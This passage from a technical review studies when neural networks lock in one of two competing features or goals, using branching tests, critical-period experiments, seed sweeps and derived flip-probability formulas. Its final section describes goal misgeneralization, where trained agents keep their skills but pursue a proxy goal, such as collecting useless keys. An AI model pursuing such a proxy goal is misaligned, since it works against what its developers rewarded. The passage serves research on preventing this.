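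We can measure when the choice becomes fixed in two ways. In a *branching test*, we copy the network at step t, train each copy to the end with a different data seed, and check on blue squares and red circles whether the copies use the same feature. If copies made at step 100 split between colour and shape while copies made at step 1,000 all use shape, the choice became fixed between those steps. In an *intervention test*, we change the training data at step t, for instance by making shape easier to extract, and check whether this changes which feature the network ends up using.

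The two tests can give different results for the same run because branching measures when chance stops affecting the choice, while intervention measures when a deliberate correction stops working. If colour has a large advantage, every copy will use colour even if the copies separate at step 0, yet a change in the data at step 100 might still make the network use shape. In both tests, copies that start late have fewer training steps left, so the choice may look fixed only because the network had too little time to change it. Most of the experiments below control for this.

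### Branching a run at different points

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version of the branching test. Frankle and colleagues trained image networks to step k, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and random image alterations. They then mixed the two final sets of weights in varying proportions, from all of one copy to all of the other, and measured the error of each mixture. The *barrier* is the highest error of any mixture minus the average error of the two trained copies. They called a network stable if the barrier, averaged over three initializations with three data orders each, was below 2%.

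| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the larger networks branched at step 0, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. To rule out an effect of shorter training, Frankle and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 copies for the full number of steps after branching, and the results were indistinguishable. The ImageNet figures are less firm because they come from test images, and on training images Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step they tried.

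A new data order disturbs the network at every step, so this test can't isolate how sensitive the network is at one moment. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) slightly changed the weights of one of two copies of a network at step t, then trained both on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic. The change was either the gradient of one extra batch or Gaussian noise, and they expressed its size relative to the network's starting weights. Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate that rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training.

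They compared the final networks with four measures:

- the distance between the two sets of weights;
- the barrier in training loss;
- the same barrier after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, since reordering units leaves a network's function unchanged;
- the angle between the two networks' internal activations on the same images, which is 0° for matching activations and 90° for unrelated ones.

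At the start of training, a change of 0.01% produced a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. After 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only a change of 10% produced any barrier. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, and earlier changes led to larger differences in activations, so Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions. They call the sensitive early period the chaotic phase.

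Training settings changed the sensitivity but did not remove it. A longer learning-rate warm-up, a batch size of 512 and a shallower, wider network all made training more stable, while weight decay and the Adam optimizer made it less stable. Even the wide network with the long warm-up had barriers after a change to its weights at step 0.

The image networks were much more stable in fine-tuning than when they started from random weights, but longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on two of five tasks the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability in OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that the longest-trained models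 had overfitted their pretraining data. Even after long pretraining, the random seed used in fine-tuning may therefore still determine which of two features of a new task a model learns.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with changes of size 10⁻⁷ and also counted the test images on which the two final networks disagreed. Changes before a certain step led to large barriers and frequent disagreement, while later changes had far less effect. That step was about 2,500 for VGG-16 and between 100 and 500 for ResNet-20.

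These numbers put the two networks in the opposite order from the results of Frankle and colleagues, where VGG-16 became stable first. The studies used different disturbances, and a network can recover from one tiny change at a stage when a new sequence of batches would still lead it to a different solution. So a commitment time applies only to the disturbance and settings used to measure it.

Networks also keep learning after the chaotic phase. Zhou and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel and found that it kept changing, though within a narrow range of directions. The later in training they froze the kernel, the better the final network generally did on test images.

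### Branches that agree in weight space

None of these branching experiments tested which of two competing features a network used, and a low barrier doesn't settle it. The two-path network provides a counterexample, calculated here. Suppose colour and shape are both always right with signals of size 1. One branch ends with colour weights of 1 and shape weights of 0, and the other ends with the reverse. A mixture that takes a share α of the first network has the output

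α² + (1 − α)²

times the right answer. This is never below one half, so every mixture classifies every training image correctly. The error barrier is zero, although the two networks disagree on every blue square.

The difference would show up in the loss here, because the squared error (with the factor of one half) rises from 0 to 0.125 at the midpoint. But if the network has only one weight per feature and no hidden layer, the output is exactly right along the whole line and even the loss barrier is zero. Kwok and colleagues found that real networks with no measurable barrier can also differ in their activations, which they attribute to different behaviour on individual images.

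A high barrier doesn't prove that two branches use different features either. Reversing the signs of both weights in a path leaves its output unchanged, but halfway between the two versions both weights are zero. The barrier and the early ranking of dictionary features in *Feature Lottery?* both describe a network's internals, but neither shows which of two predictive features drives the answer. A developer should therefore test the finished branches on images where the features conflict.

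### Critical periods

In biology, a *critical period* is a stretch of early life in which a temporary loss of sensory input does permanent damage. A kitten with one eye covered during this period may never see properly with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in image networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They blurred the CIFAR-10 images for the first t epochs by shrinking them to 8×8 pixels and enlarging them again, then trained on sharp images for 160 more epochs, whatever t was.

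If the training images stayed blurred beyond epoch 40 to 60, the network's final accuracy was much worse, with up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm when it came late in training.

The kind of change mattered as much as its timing. Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them. One explanation is that blurred images still train the network to use coarse features, giving them a head start in the race with fine ones, whereas noise gives no feature of the real images a head start. Achille and colleagues similarly suggest that blurred images teach the network that there is no fine detail to learn.

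Their experiment measures accuracy, so it shows only indirectly which features the networks used. A later experiment is closer to the choice between colour and shape. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) split each CIFAR-10 image into left and right halves and fed them to separate branches of a ResNet-18 that merged later. They first trained with only the right half blurred, then trained on sharp images for another 180 epochs.

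To see which half each unit in the last hidden layer used, the researchers varied one half while holding the other fixed, measured the variance of the unit's activation, and then swapped the halves. They subtracted the variance from changing the left half from the variance from changing the right, and divided by the sum of the two. The result is −1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, +1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that uses both equally. In networks trained normally, most units were near 0. When the right half had been blurred for long enough, the units responded only to the left half, even after 180 epochs of training with both halves sharp.

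Accuracy fell much less, because the left half alone is often enough to recognize the object. In a similar experiment with video frames, also training the network to reconstruct hidden parts of one input from another largely prevented the damage.

### Why deeper networks commit more strongly

To test whether depth alone could be the cause, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied linear networks in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. Their network has two linear pathways that receive the same input and add their outputs. They froze the weights of one pathway for 15 of 1,000 epochs, either from the start or from epoch 100, and simulated 100 random starts at each of several depths between 2 and 13 layers. When they froze a pathway from the start, the other pathway learned more of the feature, and the imbalance grew with depth. Freezing from epoch 100 favoured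 neither pathway on average.

The two-path model reproduces this. Suppose the features are tied, both paths start at 0.01, and we freeze one for the first tenth of the time a path needs to reach full size. The frozen path ends up supplying about 28% of the output with two layers but less than 0.1% with three, because with three layers the other path's relative growth rate rises as it grows. Freezing a path after training has removed the error changes nothing, since neither path is still changing.

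In a four-layer version with several features to learn, Kleinman and colleagues found that each feature had its own critical period. A freeze in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned. When they froze pathway B early and permanently removed one feature from pathway A, B later learned only that feature and left the rest to A. This network therefore commits to each feature separately, and it commits to strong features first.

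The experiment is limited because both pathways saw the same input and together always learned the same overall function, so the freeze changed only which pathway computed it. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise attributes the result to winner-take-all competition, in which one half of the network compensates for an artificial defect in the other. The choice between colour and shape does change the function, because a network that uses colour behaves differently on a blue square from one that uses shape.

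### How late a correction can come

We can also use the two-path network to calculate a deadline for correcting the data, though the example here is not a published result. Suppose a proxy feature and the intended feature both predict every training label correctly. The proxy's signal has size 1 and the intended feature's has size 0.8, and their paths grow at those rates. Both paths start at size σ, and the proxy's would reach full size after a time T = ln(1/σ).

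At time f·T the developer corrects the data so that the rates swap, for instance by fading the proxy's cue and making the intended one clearer. By then the proxy has covered a share f of its growth, measured in the logarithm of its size, and the intended feature has covered 0.8f. The proxy needs a further (1 − f)·T/0.8, and the intended feature needs (1 − 0.8f)·T. The intended feature gets there first if

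1 − 0.8f < (1 − f)/0.8, so f < 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56.

The correction therefore has to come within the first 56% of the time the proxy would have needed. Including the error that the paths share moves this deadline only to about 58% at σ = 0.01. The deadline is later for a correction that does more than swap the rates and earlier for a weaker one.

| Proxy's rate after correction | Intended feature's rate after correction | Latest time that still works |
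|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

This deadline is hard to detect from the training loss. With σ = 0.01, the proxy supplies less than 2% of the output at the 56% point, and the loss has fallen by only about 4%. With σ = 10⁻⁶, the proxy supplies about five millionths of the output at the same point. Three-layer paths have the same 56% deadline, but the proxy's weights have only slightly more than doubled by then.

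The seed also changes the deadline for a correction. When the proxy starts at 0.01, the correction can come as late as 89% of the way if the intended feature starts at twice the proxy's size, but no later than 22% if it starts at half. When the proxy starts at 10⁻⁶, the same two ratios give deadlines of 67% and 44%. A correction that works at the halfway point in one run may therefore fail in a run with a different seed.

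This example also shows how much the two tests' results can differ. If every step uses the whole training set, the data order has no effect, so the proxy wins in every branch, even those that start at step 0. But the intervention test puts the commitment time at 56%.

### Changing the choice after the deadline

The deadline is final only because both features remain right on every example. If the correction adds examples on which only the intended feature is right, a linear network still learns that feature, however late the correction comes. Matrix completion, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table, shows the same dependence on the data. Kleinman and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network on one table and then on a simpler one. Long training on the first table did lasting harm when 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were known, but with 4,000 known, the network eventually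 learned the second table correctly whatever it had learned before.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with a shortcut in photographs. The experiments varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on images without the shortcut, with weight decay fixed at 0.1.

| Correlation between shortcut and label | Accuracy without the shortcut |
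|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

With a perfect shortcut, the network did no better than guessing among the ten classes. At a correlation of 0.95, networks with moderate weight decay did best, and their total weight size rose and then fell during training. The paper interprets the fall as a late move from the shortcut to real features, which is plausible, though weight size is indirect evidence. With very little weight decay, the weights kept growing and the network continued to rely on the shortcut.

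Counterexamples can also weaken a shortcut after training, though they may not remove it. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) starts from networks that have learned to respond to a small marker patch added to CIFAR-10 images. Adding the marker changed 33.5% of their predictions on images that weren't cars, compared with 1.2% for networks trained on clean data. After further training on counterexamples, this fell to about 10%, eliminating roughly 70% of the excess over the clean networks, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

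The closest thing to a full intervention test comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studies a model that takes in video and text and develops a visual shortcut during this training. The experiment resumed training from checkpoints saved before the shortcut appeared, as it appeared, and after it had settled, each time adding a penalty against the shortcut and training for the same number of steps. The score for shortcut use fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the shortcut appeared, but only to between 0.74 and 0.78 when the penalty began as the shortcut appeared. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty began after the shortcut had settled. In another run, a penalty of intermediate strength applied throughout training let the shortcut form and then reversed it, so late correction is harder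 but still possible.

A network's early choice of feature can be reversed, whether the choice was good or bad. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how well texture predicted the label early in training. Networks trained first on data where texture was a weak cue came to rely on it less, or later, and did better when texture and object conflicted. Fine-tuning on data where texture was a reliable shortcut could quickly undo this benefit. The early choice is fixed only under ordinary further training, so a developer who fine-tunes the network on new data has to keep the shortcut from predicting the label in that data and then test the network again.

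## Measuring the threshold by training on many seeds

The only direct way to measure a flip probability is to train many networks with different seeds and count how often they learn the disadvantaged feature instead of the advantaged one.

### The procedure

1. Build test inputs on which the two features give different answers. Decide before training what counts as a win, for instance sorting more than half of the blue squares and red circles by shape.
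2. Train on an exact tie between the features to see what chance alone does.
3. Raise the advantage of one feature in steps, say δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and keep the architecture, learning rate and number of steps planned for the real run.
4. At each step, train at least 100 networks with new weight seeds and data seeds, and plot the result of every run.
5. Fit a curve to the share of runs that flipped at each step, and find the δ at which it reaches 1%.
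6. Train fresh seeds at that δ to confirm the estimate, and report the required advantage with its uncertainty.

With 1,000 test inputs, each network's score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so larger differences between networks come from training. The test should also allow for a third outcome. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found a small cluster of networks that neither counted brackets nor checked their nesting on the unfamiliar strings, but looked only at the first symbol. A developer who sorts the runs into two groups would assign these networks to one of the two expected rules.

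The developer can make an exact tie by giving the network the same feature twice, which measures chance alone, or by adjusting colour and shape until each wins half of the runs. The second method also checks the estimate of δ. If the short runs described earlier put δ at zero but colour wins 70 of 100 full runs, the estimate is wrong and the whole curve has to shift.

For step 3, the developer can make one feature easier to extract or make the other predict the wrong label more often. The second method will probably give a steeper curve, because the images on which colour is wrong keep strengthening the network's use of shape.

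### How many runs the claim needs

If the true flip probability is 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no flips in 299 runs can therefore claim a flip probability under 1% with 95% confidence. If one run flips, the same claim requires 473 runs, and if two flip, 628. A set-up with a true flip probability of 0.5% would usually fail the 299-run test, because it would produce no flips only 22% of the time.

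Running 299 networks at every step would waste most of them, so the developer fits a curve to steps where flips are common and extrapolates. The answer then depends on the curve. Suppose each feature wins half of the runs at δ = 0, and 16% of runs flip at δ = 0.2. Three of the flip formulas from earlier sections can fit both points:

| Formula | Flip probability at δ = 0.5 | Required advantage |
|---|---|---|
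| Many order-2 neurons whose contributions add up | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| One two-layer path per feature | 2.1% | 0.61 |
| Largest of many neurons of order 3 or more | 2.4% | 0.66 |

Sampling error adds to this. With 100 runs at each of the four steps and the last formula in the table, the 95% interval for the required advantage is 0.54 to 0.84, so step 6 uses new runs at the estimated threshold. These runs need new seeds because a step with a true flip probability of 2% has a 13% chance of showing no flips in 100 runs, and a developer who picks the smallest δ without flips will tend to pick one that showed none by chance.

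The interval also has to cover variation between training runs. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) notes that its main intervals don't, because they resample the test items. It compared two banks of targets under one training method and found a difference of 2.1 percentage points with the first seed and 25.0 with the second. The item-based interval for the second seed excluded zero, so a researcher with only that run would have reported a real difference.

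Averaging over seeds can also make a sharp threshold look gradual. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested a theory that predicts a sharp limit on how many exceptions a rule can have before a learner stops learning it. The accuracy of small language models fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, but each point was the mean of three networks. The mean could fall gradually even if every network had a sharp limit, provided the limit varied with the seed.

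A mean with a standard error gives a little more information than a mean alone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the mix of training levels for agents that could learn an intended goal or a proxy, and it reports means with one standard error. For ten agents with a mean of 50%, the standard error is near zero if each reaches the intended goal about half the time, and 0.17 if five always reach it and five never do.

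### An exact tie between two copies of one input

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, ran the exact-tie control on networks that combine two modalities. Each network has one branch per modality, with modules that pass information between the branches, and each branch makes its own prediction. To measure how much a branch depends on the other modality, they replaced the signal from that modality with its average over the training set and recorded the relative drop in the branch's accuracy. In a network that recognizes hand gestures, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth signal, while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour video. The difference between the two drops lies between −1 and 1, and a value near either end means that the network relies on one modality.

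For the control, they gave both branches the same images. For handwritten digits, they sampled 20 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1 and trained four networks at each, 80 in total. They also trained 27 networks on pictures of three-dimensional objects and 60 on the gestures.

The differences were spread symmetrically around zero on all three data sets, yet many individual networks relied heavily on one copy. With two distinct modalities, the mean difference rose to about 0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for the objects and 0.4 for the gestures. The shift was smallest for the object networks, which saw front and rear views that gave 89% and 88% accuracy when trained on alone.

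The order of the data can't directly favour either of two identical copies, so the starting weights must break the tie. The largest-neuron calculation matches the lopsided networks better than the averaging calculation does.

The experiment does not isolate the seed's effect on the spread, because the learning rate changed along with the starting weights, and three or four runs per learning rate are too few to separate the two. It also covers only two levels of advantage per data set, the tie and one other whose size nobody measured.

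Wu and colleagues found that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights increased the imbalance. They tried ten penalty strengths on the object pictures, with three runs each. We would expect this from the two-path network, where a path that contributes w to the output has a penalty proportional to √w. An even split between two tied features therefore has a 41% larger penalty than using one.

### Agents that learned to reach a line

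To explain an earlier result by Di Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained far more agents than is usual in this field. In the earlier experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze was changed to contain a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually went to the gem, as though it had learned the colour and ignored the shape.

The original maze was a poor test of this. The software shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels on a side before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in only about a fifth. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with pure colours and no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so 299 runs would take about 200 hours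 instead of almost 12,000.

In each experiment they trained 100 agents for 10 million steps and tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels. They recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one 96, so the step count separates agents with an unexpected preference from agents that can't find their way.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers placed an invisible object in a maze with a yellow line, and the agent stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore count picking up one object first in 80% of levels as a complete preference. If accidents are equally common whichever object the agent is heading for, an agent that picks up the gem first in a share g of the levels was heading for it in (g − 0.2)/0.6 of them. For example,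 an agent that picks up the gem first in 65% of the levels was heading for it in 75%.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. The line's shape had not changed, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the cause in the colours. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line in either grid. They hypothesise that agents relying on the red grid went to the yellow gem because a green line does not appear there, while agents relying on the green grid saw both objects and went to the line. If so, some of these agents did respond to shape, but only when both objects appeared in the grid they relied on.

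They then removed the textured backgrounds. On a black background, a yellow line looks the same in the red and green grids, which is close to the duplicated input of Wu and colleagues. When tested on a red line against a green line, 100 new agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The tie was not perfect, as agents that preferred the red line navigated less well than those that preferred the green one. The colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent may explain this difference.

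If the choice of grid explained the preference for the gem, agents that preferred the green line to the red line should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression over the 100 agents, the choice of grid explained a little over half of the variance (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it valued the line's shape more than its colour.

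To look for rarer outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on black and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, following colour rather than shape, while still navigating well. One such agent in 512 gives a 95% interval of 0.005% to 1.1% for the rate of this preference. The chance of some unusual preference is higher, since they list nine other odd agents from the same group, one of which they attribute to statistical noise.

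Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which appears in a single grid, and expected no variation between seeds. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. This split has no explanation yet, but colour and shape seem to have been nearly tied for these agents, and the seed decided which one an agent followed.

The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so a crossed design would be needed to tell which of the two mattered. Each experiment also held the advantage δ fixed at an unknown value, so it gives only one point on a flip curve, at an unknown position on the δ axis.

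### Language models trained many times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. They changed only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples between runs. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

A network can do well on such sentences by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the networks on five kinds of sentence where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

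| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The same 100 networks all used the shortcut on passives but varied widely on the other four constructions. The shortcut's advantage on passives was therefore far above the threshold. A developer who tested only passives would have concluded that the seed had no effect, which is a good reason to include several kinds of disagreement in step 1.

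Many networks must have followed the shortcut on some swapped sentences and the grammar on others. If every network had scored either 0% or 66% on these sentences, the mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the actual figure is 17. Even so, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later analysis in which dividing the 100 networks by score gives nearly the same groups as dividing them by whether low-loss paths connect their weights.

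McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier studies on artificial tasks. In one, researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule on every run. In others the rule varied between runs, with individual networks strongly biased toward one or the other. In another study, researchers trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining known operations, and only a small number generalized well, so a handful of runs would probably have missed them.

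A larger model can vary more between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* includes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. After removing the variance due to the finite test set, Jordan estimated standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the large model's remaining variance was about a hundred times greater.

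In the repeated pretraining runs of *PolyPythias*, overall accuracy varied little between seeds. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size (410 million parameters), which deviated after sudden spikes in the training loss. Agreement on individual answers was much lower, as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level. The κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and stayed near 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training.

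Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differed between models trained from five of these seeds. Up to about step 256 the models became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart as they began to use the context, while their loss kept falling. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. So the seed has most influence where the data contain little evidence, although next-word probabilities don't show which of two features a model used.

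Recent studies of language models usually use only three seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained three models for each of 96 configurations and tested 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but the gap was above 0.16 in a tenth of the cases and larger for phenomena with low accuracy. Even when three runs agree, the flip probability could be as high as 63%, so the stable cases are better evidence for the general pattern than for the stability of any one case.

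*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but their scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or the training recipe. One model left out the requested answer line on 10% of questions and another on 41%. The standard deviation of the mean score was 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The interval is wide because three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely.

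*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) dealt with the same problem by averaging over three seeds. The cognitive biases of its fine-tuned models varied moderately from seed to seed, but the averages showed a consistent pattern. These averages describe the training procedure, and the biases of the one model a developer releases may differ from them.

### How the formulas compare with these results

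The solvable models correctly predict that copies of one input win equally often, that single networks can still be very lopsided, and that the seed stops mattering when one solution has a large advantage, as on the passive sentences. Other results don't fit. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found that weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. In the path model, weight decay favours the feature with the stronger signal. The model can match their result only if a different feature has the stronger signal at two layers than at three, which its formulas don't predict.

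A developer who has run the whole sweep doesn't need the formulas for that network, because the measured curve already reflects all their inputs. The formulas would be useful for a network too large to train hundreds of times, but one measured curve isn't enough to determine their inputs. In the example above, 16% flips at δ = 0.2 fits 95 neurons per feature with growth order 3 about as well as 9,000 neurons per feature with growth order 4. For a network ten times wider, the formulas predict 8% flips with the first pair of values and 11% with the second.

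The formulas need four quantities for each feature, and each is hard to obtain for a large network before training:

- The **growth rate** needs data in which the features vary independently. For colour and shape this is easy to make. For two ways of judging whether a sentence implies another, it may not be.
- The **starting size** is a property of the random weights only for the features learned first. The language models in *PolyPythias* spend their first few hundred steps on word frequencies, so a feature that depends on context starts from whatever state that phase leaves. In the fine-tuned BERTs, the shortcut and the grammar both start from what pretraining built.
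- The **growth order** is clear for a single path. A transformer contains many paths of different lengths at once, and no published measurement gives an effective order for a feature in a large one.
- The **amplification**, or how fast a small imbalance grows, changes during training. Branching tests can estimate it, but only in a network that someone has already started to train.

### Attempts to predict the choice in advance

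Brown and Young (2026) made the most direct attempt, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in an 8 × 8 maze, either in one stage or in two stages with different goals. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To predict the agents' preferences from the training history alone, they assume that a few hidden variables determine what an agent values. They simulate how those variables would change if training pushed them towards higher reward, and fit the model's few parameters to the behaviour of trained agents.

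The model fitted well and also worked on types of training history it had not been fitted to. Some of the behaviour resembles the race between two paths. If the second-stage goal shared a feature with the first, the agents strengthened that feature and learned the new one much less than they otherwise would have.

The method does not give a flip probability. Brown and Young trained each of their 298 agents on a different history, so they had no repeated runs from which to estimate the seed's effect, and their model outputs one set of preferences per history. If a history leads to colour on half of the seeds and shape on the other half, the model can at best predict the average. Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour, while in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek colour explained most of the behaviour. Apparently, which feature has the advantage can differ even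 between similar-looking tasks.

Other methods predict the outcome only once training is under way or finished. Wu and colleagues computed how fast each branch's weights were changing relative to their size, and this rate closely tracked which modality the network relied on. Li and colleagues used a finished network's attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict which bracket rule it would follow, without testing it on strings where the rules disagree. *PolyPythias* used statistics of the weights at successive checkpoints to predict the final accuracy of the 410-million-parameter models. The prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps and was based on ten runs, two of which were extreme. At the other sizes, the fit ranged from moderate to almost none.

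The remaining option is to extrapolate from smaller networks, but the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, while the larger BERT varied far more than the smaller one. A developer should therefore run the sweep at two or three sizes and check whether the required advantage rises or falls with size before applying the result to a model that can be trained only once.

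## Giving the intended goal a reliable advantage over proxy goals

When two goals would have earned an agent the same reward throughout training, the agent may end up pursuing either one. The formulas for competing features then apply to competing goals, and they give the margin the intended goal needs to be learned reliably.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one that earned its reward. In a game with pits, such an agent jumps over every pit but arrives at the wrong place, while an agent that has lost its skills falls in. Goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can reach much worse states than a clumsy one.

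Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal R. The other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Each explanation averages over all its candidates, with prior weights η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

An agent has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on scripted paths through a small grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for paths that always led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so in the video games below the researchers watched where the agents went instead.

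Misgeneralization requires a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. These conditions are common, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn, because they may rest on simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which required a key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

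### How many separating examples the race requires

A goal implies a behaviour just as a feature implies an answer, so a proxy's predictivity is the share of training examples on which its behaviour earns the reward. Suppose the intended goal is always right and the proxy is wrong on a share r of the examples, called separating examples. The proxy's predictivity is then 1 − r, and its growth rate is multiplied by 2(1 − r) − 1 = 1 − 2r.

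Let k be the proxy's ease, meaning its growth rate relative to the intended goal's when both are always right. The intended goal's advantage is

δ = 1 / (k·(1 − 2r)) − 1.

If δ* is the advantage that the network requires, solving for r gives

r = ½·(1 − 1/(k·(1 + δ*))).

This calculation, like the flip formulas behind it, comes from the simple models and is not a published result. For one two-layer path per goal and σ = 10⁻⁶, the required advantage δ* is 0.30. If the two goals are equally easy, about 12% of the examples must be separating for the flip probability to fall to 1%. If the proxy is twice as easy, about 31% must be. The table also includes the required advantages for other networks from earlier sections.

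| Proxy's ease k | One path, σ = 10⁻⁶ | One path, σ = 0.01 | 1,000 neurons, order 3 | 1,000 paths, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 17% | 6% | none |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 18% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 37% | 32% | 25% |

The last column describes networks whose starting weights hardly matter. They need only a tiny share when the two goals are equally easy, but 25% when the proxy is twice as easy. When the proxy is k times as easy, networks learn it faster than the intended goal at any share below ½·(1 − 1/k), so reducing the seed's influence only makes them learn the proxy more reliably.

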